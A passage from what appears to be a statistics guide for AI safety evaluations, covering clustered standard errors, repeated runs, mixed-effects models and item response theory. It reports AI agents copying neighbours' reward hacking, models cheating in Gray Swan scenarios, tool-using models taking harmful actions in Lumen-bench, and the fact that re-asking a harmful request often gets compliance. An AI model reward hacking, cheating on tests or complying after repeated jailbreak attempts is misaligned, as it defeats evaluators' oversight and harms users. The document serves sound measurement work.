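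Conditions that the evaluator chose on purpose are not clusters in this sense. In Kouremetis's hacking tests, the three versions of the instructions are the conditions being compared. To make a claim about hacking tasks in general, the evaluator needs to cluster the results by task.

Some tests have no single correct level for clustering. If an evaluator combines 50 harmful requests with 10 jailbreak templates (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards), two prompts can share a request or a template. Two-way clustering accounts for both kinds of overlap by adding the variance estimates clustered by request and by template, then subtracting the estimate clustered by their combination. A mixed-effects model can instead give requests and templates separate random effects.

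Runs of AI agents may also influence each other directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256 where they could see their neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Evaluators should treat the whole of such a network as one cluster, even if each agent had a different task and random seed.

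When it is unclear which level to cluster at, the coarser one is usually safer. If results within the larger clusters are unrelated, the clustered standard error will on average be close to the ordinary one. The evaluator should choose the level before seeing the results, to avoid favoring whichever one gives the narrowest interval.

### Too few clusters

Coarse clustering leaves fewer clusters, and the clustered formula is reliable only when there are many. With G clusters of equal size, its variance estimate is on average (G − 1)/G times the true variance, because it uses deviations from the sample average. Correcting for this raises A's standard error from 5.6 to 5.7 points. Evaluators also commonly replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.09 for 20 clusters. A's interval then runs from 77% to 101%.

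Neither correction fixes the larger problem that a few unusual clusters can determine the estimate. Family 20 alone supplies 64% of the sum of squares behind A's standard error of 5.6 points. If 5% of harmful requests are like those in family 20, a test with 20 families has a 36% chance of including no such family and a 26% chance of including at least two. The test also looks most precise when it misses the requests that A fails. With a family that A always passes in place of family 20, A would have scored 94% with a standard error of 3.2 points. With a second family like family 20 in place of one that A always passes, A would have scored 84% with a standard error of 7.0 points.

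In the extreme case, a model passes every run in some families and fails every run in the rest. The 20 families are then equivalent to 20 single results, so the clustered interval has the same poor coverage as the usual interval on a 20-item test, about 64% when the true pass rate is 95%.

Resampling whole clusters is an alternative to the formula. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers this kind of bootstrap for related items and for repeated runs of one item. Each resample of A's data would draw 20 families with replacement and keep all 25 responses from each. The middle 95% of the resampled pass rates runs from 77% to 98%, which at least stays below 100%. But resampling cannot produce a kind of family that the original test missed.

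Another option is to use the effective sample size, 32, as n in the Wilson formula, which gives A an interval of 74% to 96%. This interval extends much lower than the others, which is sensible when one request in 20 failed every time. It is still approximate, because the effective sample size is estimated from only 20 families, and the only real way to improve it is to write more requests.

### How many runs per item are worth buying

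Miller calculates how much repeated runs help when the items' pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Item noise is then 1/12 and run noise 1/6. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance of the average by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. Unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds. Miller generally advises adding runs until the remaining run noise is small compared with the item noise.

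A's results would reach that point sooner. If the 100 prompts were unrelated, A's standard error would be 3.1 points with one run per prompt, 2.5 with five and 2.3 with unlimited runs. With the actual families, the figures are 5.9, 5.6 and 5.5. The 400 extra responses from running each prompt five times reduced the error by about 0.3 points. Running 500 unrelated prompts once each would have produced the same number of responses with a standard error of 1.4 points, and the pooled formula would have been correct.

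New prompts cost more than new runs, however, because someone has to write and check them. If a new item costs c times as much as a run, the most precise test for a fixed budget uses about

K = √(c × run noise / item noise)

runs per item. For unrelated prompts with A's noise levels, K is about 1 if c is 1, and about 4 if c is 20. Agent tests often have expensive environments, so several runs per task can be a reasonable purchase. At least two runs on some items are also necessary to estimate run noise at all.

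Averaging runs may help more when the evaluator compares two models on the same items, because much of the item noise cancels. Wang found that run noise usually made up most of the remaining noise. That finding comes from tests of correctness and doesn't account for clusters of related prompts, so it may not apply to safety tests built from such prompts.

### Refusals that change from run to run

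Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured run noise directly by giving four open models 876 harmful requests from the public benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of five random seeds and four temperatures. *Temperature* controls how random the choice of each word is, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely next word. An AI grader labelled each of the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial help or compliance.

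| Model | Prompts with more than one label, all 20 settings | Five seeds at temperature 0 | Five seeds at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the number of runs. A prompt that a model refuses 95% of the time has a 23% chance of getting mixed labels in five runs and a 64% chance in 20. Using three labels instead of two also raises the percentages. When Larsen rescored the responses as pass or fail, the average over the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial help counted as a fail and to 11.4% when it counted as a pass.

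Unstable prompts were more common in some topics than others. In an exploratory analysis, 89% of the 112 copyright requests had fewer than 16 of their 20 labels in agreement, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Copyright requests therefore look like a cluster. Larsen's intervals for the figures in the first column, about three points either way, are probably too narrow because they treat all 876 prompts as independent.

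Larsen also calculated how often a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label for the same prompt. Agreement was 92.5% across all 20 settings. With the temperature fixed, it fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are slightly too high because the single run also counts toward the majority it is compared with.

This evidence supports the claim that one run can easily mislabel an individual prompt. Larsen goes further, concluding that aggregate pass rates may be "highly sensitive to random seed choice" and that evaluators with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions. But the average of single runs is still an unbiased estimate of the pass rate at that setting. A prompt with pass probability x scores 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is x, and the expected average is the average of the x's. If A's recorded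 rates are its true ones and each prompt is run once, each of the 15 prompts that A passes 60% of the time would score 0 or 1, and every one of those scores would be a wrong estimate of its prompt's pass rate. On average, though, nine of the 15 would pass and A would score 89% overall.

The published figures also limit how much a change of seed could move the average. For an item with pass probability x, let v = x(1 − x). The chance that five runs disagree is 1 − x⁵ − (1 − x)⁵ = 5v(1 − v). Because v cannot exceed 1/4, v is at most 4/15 of that chance. Llama 3.1 8B had mixed labels on 23.6% of prompts at temperature 1, so its run noise, the average of v, was at most about 0.063. Over 876 prompts, this gives a standard error of 0.85 points or less. Two evaluators with different seeds would typically differ by about one point, and rarely by more than 2.4. Larsen's warning applies much more strongly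 to small tests, since with 50 prompts the same run noise could give each evaluator a standard error of 3.5 points.

Taking a majority vote across runs, which Larsen recommends for high-stakes decisions, would introduce a bias that single runs don't have. Model A refused 15 of the prompts in 3 out of 5 runs each. A majority vote would count all 15 as passes and raise the model's score from 89% to 95%, even though it complied with those requests 40% of the time. Evaluators who have several runs should average them instead.

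Repeated runs are still useful for finding the prompts on which a model is unreliable, which matters because an attacker can ask again. For prompts where at least one of the 20 responses complied, Larsen estimated that the median number of attempts needed to get a compliant response was two. If A's true pass rate on a prompt is 60%, it has an 8% chance of refusing five attempts in a row.

### Why a lower temperature does not solve the problem

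Some run noise remains even when the temperature is set to 0. Larsen compared the text of the five responses to each prompt at temperature 0 and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text for 73.4% of prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The likely cause is rounding in the graphics processors, which can vary with how the software groups requests. The grader also added some noise. For nine of the 154 prompts on which all five Qwen responses were identical, it gave them different labels.

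Perfect repeatability would not make the test more precise either. A pass-fail result with average p has total variance p(1 − p), however that total divides into item noise and run noise. With one run per item, lowering the temperature mostly turns run noise into item noise, which more runs cannot reduce. In Miller's example, pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, every item above 50% becomes a certain pass and every item below 50% a certain fail. Run noise disappears, item noise rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and the total stays at 1/4. Wang found a similar pattern when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run noise was larger than item noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total was similar.

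The same rounding can also change the average. Miller shows that if pass probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it raises the average from 67% to 75%. Suppose A and B always gave their more common response at temperature 0. A's 15 prompts with a 60% pass rate would all pass, raising its score from 89% to 95%. B passes 20% of the time in family 19 and 40% in family 20, so both families would fail and its score would drop from 93% to 90%. A would then rank above B, but at a temperature that users may never encounter.

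Miller therefore advises testing at the temperature of interest and averaging over runs. If the model's whole answer is a single word, the evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to that word instead, which removes the noise between runs without changing the model's behaviour. Safety tests can rarely do this, because a grader usually needs a full response to judge whether the model refused.

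### Clustering in the Gray Swan tracker

Gray Swan's cheating rates are averages over 25 scenarios, and Faisal reports five runs for each variant. If each scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% fits, but GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen's 18.6% do not. Some scenarios therefore probably have several variants, which would put the total above 125 runs per model.

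Faisal reports confidence intervals but does not say how they were calculated. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8% around a rate of 4.1%, is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. It therefore includes some allowance for clustering if the model had several hundred runs, but almost none if it had close to 125.

With 125 runs, five in each scenario, the design effect is 1 + 4ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same scenario. The intervals below use the Wilson formula with the effective sample size.

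| ρ within a scenario | Effective number of runs | Standard error | 95% interval around 4.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 1.8 points | 1.8% to 9.2% |
| 0.25 | 63 | 2.5 points | 1.3% to 12.2% |
| 0.5 | 42 | 3.1 points | 1.0% to 14.9% |
| 1 | 25 | 4.0 points | 0.7% to 19.7% |

The true ρ is probably well above zero, because some scenarios offer a much more tempting shortcut than others. An evaluator with the scenario-level results doesn't have to guess ρ, because the clustered standard error is the standard deviation of the 25 scenario rates divided by √25. A model that cheated in all five runs of one scenario and never elsewhere would have a rate of 4% and a standard error of 4.0 points. If it instead cheated once in each of five scenarios, its rate would still be 4%, but its standard error would be only 1.6 points.

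The 25 scenarios share 11 environments, so even the scenarios may not be independent. Faisal says that Gray Swan publishes its results by environment, so readers could cluster at that level too. They would then have only 11 clusters, about half the number of families in the invented test.

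## What does a mixed-effects logistic model add to the average?

The clustered standard error gives a reliable margin of error for A's 89%, but it combines all the sources of variation in the results. It doesn't show whether A always fails a few requests or occasionally fails many, or whether A and B fail the same ones. A mixed-effects logistic model separates the sources of variation and estimates the size of each. But it requires assumptions about how difficulty varies between prompts, and those assumptions are hardest to check when failures are rare, as they often are in safety tests.

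### One term at a time

If the regression gave each AI model a single number and nothing else, a value of 3 would mean a 95% chance of passing every item. A's results rule that out, because A passed all 25 runs in some families and none in another. The regression therefore adds a deviation for each source of variation:

log-odds of passing = model effect + item effect + family effect + item-by-model effect

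The *item effect* is how much easier or harder one prompt is than the average prompt, for all AI models. The *family effect* is the same difference for a whole family of rewordings. The *item-by-model effect* is how much better or worse one AI model does on one prompt than the other three terms predict.

Suppose A has a model effect of 3, a family has an effect of −1, and one of its wordings has an item effect of −0.5. The log-odds are then 1.5, which is an 82% chance of passing. If A is unusually weak on this wording, with an item-by-model effect of −1.5, the log-odds fall to 0 and the chance to 50%. The family and item effects are the same for B, but its item-by-model effect could be positive. Run noise needs no term, because each run is a random draw with the probability given by the log-odds.

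The model effects are *fixed*, meaning the regression estimates each one separately and assumes nothing about how they relate. This suits an evaluator who wants to know about A and B in particular. The other three effects are *random*. The 100 prompts matter mainly as a sample of harmful requests, so the regression treats their effects as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and estimates its standard deviation. The item-by-model effects are also random because each new item would have its own. Fixed item effects would also fail in practice because both models passed every run on 80 of the 100 prompts, and the best-fitting fixed effect for such a prompt is infinite.

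In lme4, a widely used package for the programming language R, the formula is

```
glmer(pass ~ 0 + model + (1 | item) + (1 | family) + (1 | item:model),
      data = results, family = binomial)
```

The term `0 + model` gives each AI model its own level, and each `(1 | x)` adds a random effect for every value of x. The argument `family = binomial` sets the outcome type to pass-fail and is unrelated to prompt families. With only the model and item terms, the regression has the form of the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory.

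### Why the item-by-model term matters

The item and family effects are the same for both AI models, so they cancel when an evaluator subtracts A's log-odds from B's. What remains on any one item is the difference between the model effects plus the difference between the two item-by-model effects. With n items and K runs each, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly

(2 × item-by-model variance + 2 × run noise / K) / n

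with run noise measured on the log-odds scale. A regression without the item-by-model term drops the first part. It assumes that B's advantage over A is identical on every item, so the only uncertainty left is run noise, and enough runs would shrink that to almost nothing. A thousand runs per prompt would then appear to settle how A and B compare on all harmful requests, on the evidence of 100 prompts.

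B's pass rate is four points higher than A's. If run noise were the only source of uncertainty, this gap would have a standard error of about 1.2 points and would be more than three standard errors from zero. Allowing the gap to vary from prompt to prompt raises the standard error to 1.7 points. But the rewordings in each family gave identical results, so the gap varies between families, not between prompts within a family. Allowing for that variation raises the standard error to 3.9 points, about as large as the gap. For this test, the formula therefore also needs `(1 | family:model)`.

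Leaving out the item-by-model term makes the interval for a difference between two models too narrow when there are repeated runs. The term matters less when each model answers each item once, because the total variance is then the same however it divides into item noise and run noise. The plain item term is still essential, because leaving it out makes the interval too wide. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects, using a linear version of the regression. With a random effect for subject only, the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding a random effect for each question cut it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a direct calculation on paired differences.

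Disagreement of this kind is common in real data. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Two large models scored 64.97% and 64.85%, but one did better on the order of adjectives and the other on logical deduction. Two smaller models were four answers apart on 250 questions about humorous edits to names, but one led by about 30 points where the correct option was A and trailed by about 35 where it was C. The item-by-model effects in these data are shared across groups of items, so a term that treats them as independent draws would still understate the uncertainty. These were capability tests, and safety tests may show more or less disagreement.

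*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found a similar pattern when several language models scored the same texts. Some models scored consistently higher or lower than others, which accounted for 33.4% of the variation. Another 32.2% came from differences in how models scored particular texts, together with any random noise.

Published analyses often omit the term. Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, gave three models 25 questions about R, three times each, and used a random effect for the question alone. They estimated a difference of 0.55 in log-odds between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, and a Bayesian version of the analysis gave a 92.3% probability that Claude was better. That probability is probably too high as a claim about new questions, because the regression treats three runs of one question as three separate comparisons. Their printed 95% interval, from −0.09 to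 1.18, also looks too narrow, since their own significance test implies about −0.2 to 1.3.

Omitting a paper-by-model term leaves some conclusions intact. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a mixed-effects logistic model to compare language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, with a random effect for the paper but no paper-by-model term. It found no significant difference between four of the models and a reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The missing term is unlikely to explain this result, since including it would normally widen the intervals.

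*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies in which AI graded short answers, likewise found that regressions with only simple random effects could give over-optimistic results. But including every possible term also causes problems. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) counts 90 parameters in the fullest regression for a three-factor experiment, and reports that the software often fails to find a solution even for small designs. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) recommends comparing regressions to check which random effects the data support. When two AI models answer the same items several times, the item-by-model term or its family version should stay in by default, because the design gives a reason to expect it.

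### From log-odds back to a pass rate

There are two ways to convert a model effect into the pass rate that readers want. For example, a simple mixed-effects logistic regression might have a fixed effect of 3 and item effects with a standard deviation of 2.

| Item | Log-odds | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations harder | −1 | 27% |
| One standard deviation harder | 1 | 73% |
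| Average | 3 | 95% |
| One standard deviation easier | 5 | 99% |
| Two standard deviations easier | 7 | 99.9% |

The AI model passes an item of average difficulty 95% of the time, but its pass rate over the whole population of items is only about 87%. Hard items pull the average down more than easy items lift it. The chance of passing is 22 points lower on an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only four points higher on an item one standard deviation easier. The AI model fails the hardest 7% of items more often than it passes them, and these items account for over a third of its failures.

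An evaluator who reported 95% as the pass rate would imply a failure rate of 5% instead of 13%. The correct conversion averages the chance of passing over the normal distribution of difficulty. A good approximation is to divide the fixed effect by √(1 + 0.346σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the random effects, and convert the result to a probability. Here that gives 3/1.54 = 1.94, or 87%. If the regression has several random effects, σ² is the sum of their variances. *Mothers with higher twinning propensity had lower fertility in pre-industrial Europe*, a demographic study, uses the same averaging and calculates its intervals by repeatedly simulating data from the fitted regression and refitting the regression to the simulated data.

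The size of an effect can also differ between the two scales. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 AI models that could use software tools by sending them harmful workplace requests, with instructions either to refuse unethical requests or neutral in content. Harmful actions rose from 2.76% of responses under the ethical instructions to 13.64% under the neutral ones, which multiplies the odds by 5.6 across the pooled responses. The paper's logistic regression, which gives each AI model its own level, estimated that the odds for a single AI model are multiplied by 11.5 under otherwise equal conditions. The AI models started from very different failure rates, and averaging over them makes the change in odds look smaller than it is for a typical model.

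*A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* calls these two kinds of coefficient *marginal* and *conditional*. Evaluators who need only marginal coefficients can estimate them directly with generalized estimating equations, a form of regression that allows for correlated results within each group without estimating an effect for every item. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of refusals in English and five Indic languages, used this method and grouped the responses by prompt. The method assumes less about item difficulty than a mixed-effects model does, but it doesn't show which prompts are hard.

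### Partial pooling and variance components

The regression also estimates a pass probability for each item. With ordinary averages in place of log-odds, partial pooling has a simple formula. The estimate is a weighted average of the item's own pass rate and the overall pass rate, and the weight on the item's own rate is

item noise / (item noise + run noise / K)

More runs raise this weight, and so does a wider spread of difficulty. The logistic version has no formula this short but behaves in the same way. With a fixed effect of 3 and an item standard deviation of 2, it gives these estimates:

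| Runs passed | Raw pass rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 95% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 70% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 22% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 61% |

The estimates are more accurate on average than the raw rates if the items are draws from one population, but they can be badly wrong for any single item. An AI model that always complies with a certain request would still get a 22% estimated chance of refusing it after five runs, because it refuses most other requests. Partial pooling is therefore useful for ranking prompts by difficulty, but it shouldn't be a reason to judge a particular failure less serious.

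The estimated variances of the random effects are called *variance components*. If the family variance is large, the evaluator needs more families. If the item-by-model variance is large, the two AI models fail on different prompts, and a user can infer little from one overall ranking about how the models compare on any particular kind of request.

These variances are on the log-odds scale. Software often reports the share of variance that comes from items, counting run noise as π²/3, or 3.29, the variance of the standard logistic distribution. For an item standard deviation of 2, that share is 4/(4 + 3.29), or 55%, but the correlation between two runs of the same item, scored as 0 or 1, is only about 31%. Mandujano Reyes warns that the share isn't the correlation of the observed scores, so an evaluator who put the 55% into the design-effect formula would overstate the clustering.

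### NIST's regression results

Keller and colleagues tested these regressions on simulated data and on 22 frontier language models. The three benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, which measure knowledge and reasoning rather than safety.

NIST compared three intervals for generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The interval from a simple average was the widest, the interval that used repeated runs without a regression was narrower, and the interval from the mixed-effects regression was the narrowest. The accuracy estimates were similar. NIST supports the regression when it is "well specified", meaning that its extra assumptions fit the data. A narrower interval is an improvement only if its coverage is still close to 95%.

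In NIST's analysis, the variance components showed a difference between two BIG-Bench Hard tasks that the averages did not. One task has word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on each, but results on the table task varied more between questions and less between runs of the same question than results on the logic task did.

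The same contrast would matter in a safety test. If a model always refuses the same 83% of harmful requests and always complies with the rest, repeating a refused request doesn't help an attacker. If it instead has an 83% chance of refusing any harmful request each time it is asked, an attacker who makes the same request ten times has an 84% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

NIST also used the estimated item effects to examine the benchmark. The chemistry questions were especially hard for the tested models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. A safety evaluator could likewise use item effects to find prompts with surprising results, which may be ambiguous or wrongly graded.

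### HiBayES and its claims

In HiBayES, the Bayesian version of the regression, the evaluator sets a prior for every unknown, including the standard deviations of the random effects. Before fitting, the evaluator simulates data from the priors to check that they imply plausible results. The software then draws thousands of samples from the posterior distribution in four separate sequences, and Luettgau and colleagues describe how to check that the sequences agree. The evaluator can also compare regressions by WAIC, which estimates how well each would predict new data.

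The first worked case covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The framework's Bayesian estimates are 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The usual 95% intervals are almost identical, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues instead compare the Bayesian intervals with the ordinary standard errors, which they consider too narrow and overconfident. But a standard error will always look narrower, because it covers only about half the distance from the estimate to the end of a 95% interval.

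The paper's other objections to simple methods are also weaker than they appear:

- It states that standard errors based on the central limit theorem, and the t-tests that use them, need normally distributed data, but the theorem covers ones and zeros too. The real weakness is in small tests or with rare failures, and a Wilson interval fixes much of that for a single pass rate.
- It argues that a t-test of coding against reasoning needs lists of equal length, so the evaluator must pad one or discard data. That applies only to paired tests. The coding and reasoning items are different items, so the right comparison is between independent samples, which can have any sizes. It gives a difference of 37 points with a standard error of 1.5.
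- It objects that the pooled average leans towards reasoning, which has more items. That is true, since the pooled figure is about 78% while the framework's overall estimate lies midway between the two domains. However, an evaluator can also average the two domain rates with equal weight, and the standard error of that average is easy to calculate if these two domains are the only ones of interest.

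Hierarchical regression is more useful when there are many small groups, but the priors then have more influence. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains is a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1, which puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. If a typical domain had a pass rate of 70%, a standard deviation of 0.2 would place nearly all domains between 61% and 78%. The two real domains had pass rates of 47% and 84%, which are 1.8 apart in log-odds.

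With thousands of items, this prior has little effect on each domain's own estimate, but it strongly affects the estimated spread between domains because there are only two. The standard deviation estimated from the two domains alone is about 1.3, and adding the prior lowers the most likely value to about 0.35. The interval for performance across domains in general is therefore much narrower than two such different domains could justify.

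In a small test, the same prior would largely determine the estimates. Suppose each domain had 20 items and the AI model passed 9 in one and 17 in the other. The regression would estimate pass rates of about 63% and 65%, although the raw rates are 45% and 85%. Luettgau and colleagues describe priors of this sort as mildly informative and recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. The estimates would be stable, but mainly because the prior strongly favors small differences between domains. An evaluator with few groups should repeat the analysis with a wider prior, such as a half-normal with scale 1, and publish both results.

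The framework's second case compares two AI models on four benchmarks. Its intervals are again almost exactly as wide as those from the ordinary formula. It also judges differences by whether intervals overlap, which is a separate weakness.

The strongest evidence for the framework comes from tests of agents. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, about ten times per task at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, a model either passed every run or failed every run. They compared an ordinary binomial regression with a beta-binomial one, which gives each combination of model, task and reasoning level its own probability of success. The beta-binomial version in effect includes an item-by-model term that the binomial version lacks, and it had the better WAIC, which is good evidence that analyses of agent tests should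 include such a term.

### Models that never fail

If an AI model has probability p of passing each run, its probability of passing all n runs is pⁿ, which is highest at p = 1. The log-odds of 1 are infinite, so no finite model effect fits best. Statisticians call this *separation*, and it affects the safest models in a comparison.

In Lumen-bench, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each took no harmful action in 6,480 trials, so Bonás and colleagues had to drop all three from their logistic regression. The estimate that neutral instructions multiply the odds of harmful action by 11.5 therefore comes only from the other 27 AI models, which sometimes did take harmful action.

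Software does not always make the problem obvious. *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression* (Sterzinger and Kosmidis, 2022) examines 79 records of whether sea stars attacked coral. The best-fitting effects are infinite, but two standard fitting routines stopped early and estimated one of them as 15.9 and 15.4, with standard errors of about 10. Among 10,000 simulated data sets like this one, ordinary maximum likelihood had trouble with 9.25%.

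A prior or a penalty keeps the estimates finite by making extreme values less favourable. However, Sterzinger and Kosmidis found that the default normal and t priors in blme, an R package, pulled the effects much too far towards zero, so confidence intervals contained the true values too rarely. The estimates also depended on the arbitrary choice of baseline. With the normal prior, the estimated difference between unprotected coral and coral with two protective species was 4.73 or 5.75, depending on which of the two was the baseline. Sterzinger and Kosmidis propose a weaker penalty that has less effect as the data grow and doesn't depend on the baseline.

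A penalty can't supply information that is missing from the data. In the simplest case, with one pass rate and no random effects, a penalty based on the Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding half a pass and half a fail to the data. After 6,480 passes and no failures, it gives an estimated failure rate of 0.008%, and a penalty half as strong would give 0.004%. Publishing an upper bound as well is more informative. If the 6,480 trials were independent, the 95% upper bound would be 0.05%. But Lumen-bench built them from only 108 scenarios, and counting each scenario as one trial gives a bound of 2.7%.

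### Variance estimates of zero

Rare failures also make the spread of difficulty hard to estimate. Suppose B had failed only three of its 500 runs, each in a different family. These failures show no sign of clustering, so maximum likelihood would estimate both the item and family variances as exactly zero, which lme4 calls a *singular fit*. The regression would then treat all 500 runs as independent and give a narrow interval, even though the test covers only 20 requests and three failures are too few to show that the requests are equally difficult.

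Mandujano Reyes ran into this problem in a simulation whose data did contain clusters. The regression estimated both variances as zero, which hid the clustering, and the final version used the clustered standard error instead. Evaluators should treat a zero estimate as a sign that the data are too sparse, not as evidence that all prompts are alike.

A prior that makes a standard deviation of zero impossible prevents the collapse. The default prior in blme does this, but Sterzinger and Kosmidis found that it still allowed extremely large values, so their penalty discourages both extremes. The half-normal prior with scale 0.1 in the HiBayES examples is a poor remedy because it pulls the standard deviation towards zero. With few failures, any answer depends on the prior, so the evaluator should choose a prior that reflects how much similar prompts have differed in earlier tests.

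### When difficulty does not follow a bell curve

The regression assumes that item effects on the log-odds scale follow a normal distribution. Safety results can instead include a large group of requests that an AI model almost always refuses and a small group that it almost never refuses. Suppose that 90% of items have log-odds of 5 and 10% have log-odds of −2. The true failure rate is 9.4%, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would imply 6.0%. A regression fitted to the observed passes and fails would partly correct for this, but it could still misjudge the number of very hard requests.

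Under a normal distribution with the fixed effect of 3 and standard deviation of 2 used earlier, the AI model would fail more than nine times in ten on only about 0.5% of items. On one of its 20 requests, A failed every run. One request is weak evidence, but if 5% of harmful requests are like it, that normal distribution understates their share by a factor of ten.

An evaluator can check the assumption by simulating new results from the fitted regression and counting how many items pass every run, some runs or none. If many more items never pass in the real test than in the simulations, the evaluator can try a beta-binomial regression or one that allows for two groups of items. A quicker check is to convert the regression's estimate to a population pass rate and compare it with the plain average. In a balanced test the two should be close, and if they are not, the plain average with a clustered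 standard error is safer to report.

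## How does item response theory separate item difficulty from model safety?

A pass rate depends on both the AI model and the test, so two pass rates are directly comparable only if both models answered the same items, which often isn't the case. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of attack success rates. Attackers adapt their prompts to the model they are attacking, so each model faces a different test, and its attack success rate depends on both its safety and the difficulty of that test. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each item and accounts for it when scoring the models.

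### The Rasch model

The statistician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960:

P(pass) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the AI model's latent safety score, b is the item's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log-odds to a probability. An AI model has a 50% chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals the model's score, a 73% chance if the item is one unit easier, 88% if it is two units easier, and 27% if it is one unit harder.

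This is a mixed-effects logistic model under another name. A regression with only model and item terms has

log-odds of passing = model effect + item effect

and the Rasch model has log-odds of θ − b. Renaming the model effect θ and the item effect −b turns one into the other. An AI model with an effect of 3, on an item with an effect of −2, has log-odds of 1 and a 73% chance of passing. In Rasch's notation, θ is 3, b is 2 and the chance is the same.

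The two traditions differ in what they treat as random. The regression for A and B had fixed model effects and random item effects. Item response theory usually does the reverse, with a fixed difficulty for each item and AI models drawn from a normal distribution. In lme4, that version is

```
glmer(pass ~ 0 + item + (1 | model),
      data = results, family = binomial)
```

When every AI model has answered the same items, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as the plain average does. The best-fitting θ for each AI model is the value at which its expected number of passes equals its observed number, so more passes always mean a higher θ. B would therefore still outrank A on the invented test.

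### Discrimination, guessing and slips

Some items separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination, a:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

An AI model one unit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of passing if a is 0.5, 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2. Newsom (2025), in *Item Response Models*, describes this as a logistic regression with an unobserved predictor, θ. Expanding a(θ − b) gives aθ − ab, so a is the slope and −ab the intercept. Ordinary mixed-model software can't fit this version because it multiplies two unknowns, a and θ.

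Discrimination also changes how passes count towards the score. In the two-parameter model, the best-fitting θ depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items passed, so a pass on an item with a = 2 counts four times as much as a pass on one with a = 0.5. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different scores. A safety evaluator may not want this, because discrimination measures how well an item agrees with the rest of the test, not how much damage a failure would cause. A prompt about nerve agents could have low discrimination, and so add little to the score, even if it is the most important item on the test.

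A three-parameter model adds a *guessing* parameter g, which is the lowest possible chance of passing:

P(pass) = g + (1 − g)σ(a(θ − b))

On a question with four options, the guessing parameter g might be 25%. In a refusal test, a lenient grader has the same effect as guessing, because even an AI model with no safeguards gets some passes. A four-parameter IRT model adds a *slip* parameter, which keeps the highest chance of passing below 100%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried both parameters on their eight benchmarks. The guessing parameter improved the fit only on HarmBench, where they suspect the AI grader was lenient, and the slip parameter didn't improve it on any benchmark.

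### Two models tested on different items

Suppose an evaluator tests two more invented models, C and D, on 100 items each. Every item has a = 1 and is either easy (b = −2) or hard (b = 1). C gets 80 easy items and 20 hard ones. D, which has a reputation for safety, gets 20 easy items and 80 hard ones.

C's true score is 0, so it passes an easy item with probability σ(2) = 88% and a hard one with probability σ(−1) = 27%. Its expected pass rate is 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 27%, or 76%. D's true score is 1, so its probabilities are 95% and 50%. Its expected pass rate is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50%, or 59%, which is 17 points lower than C's even though D is the safer model.

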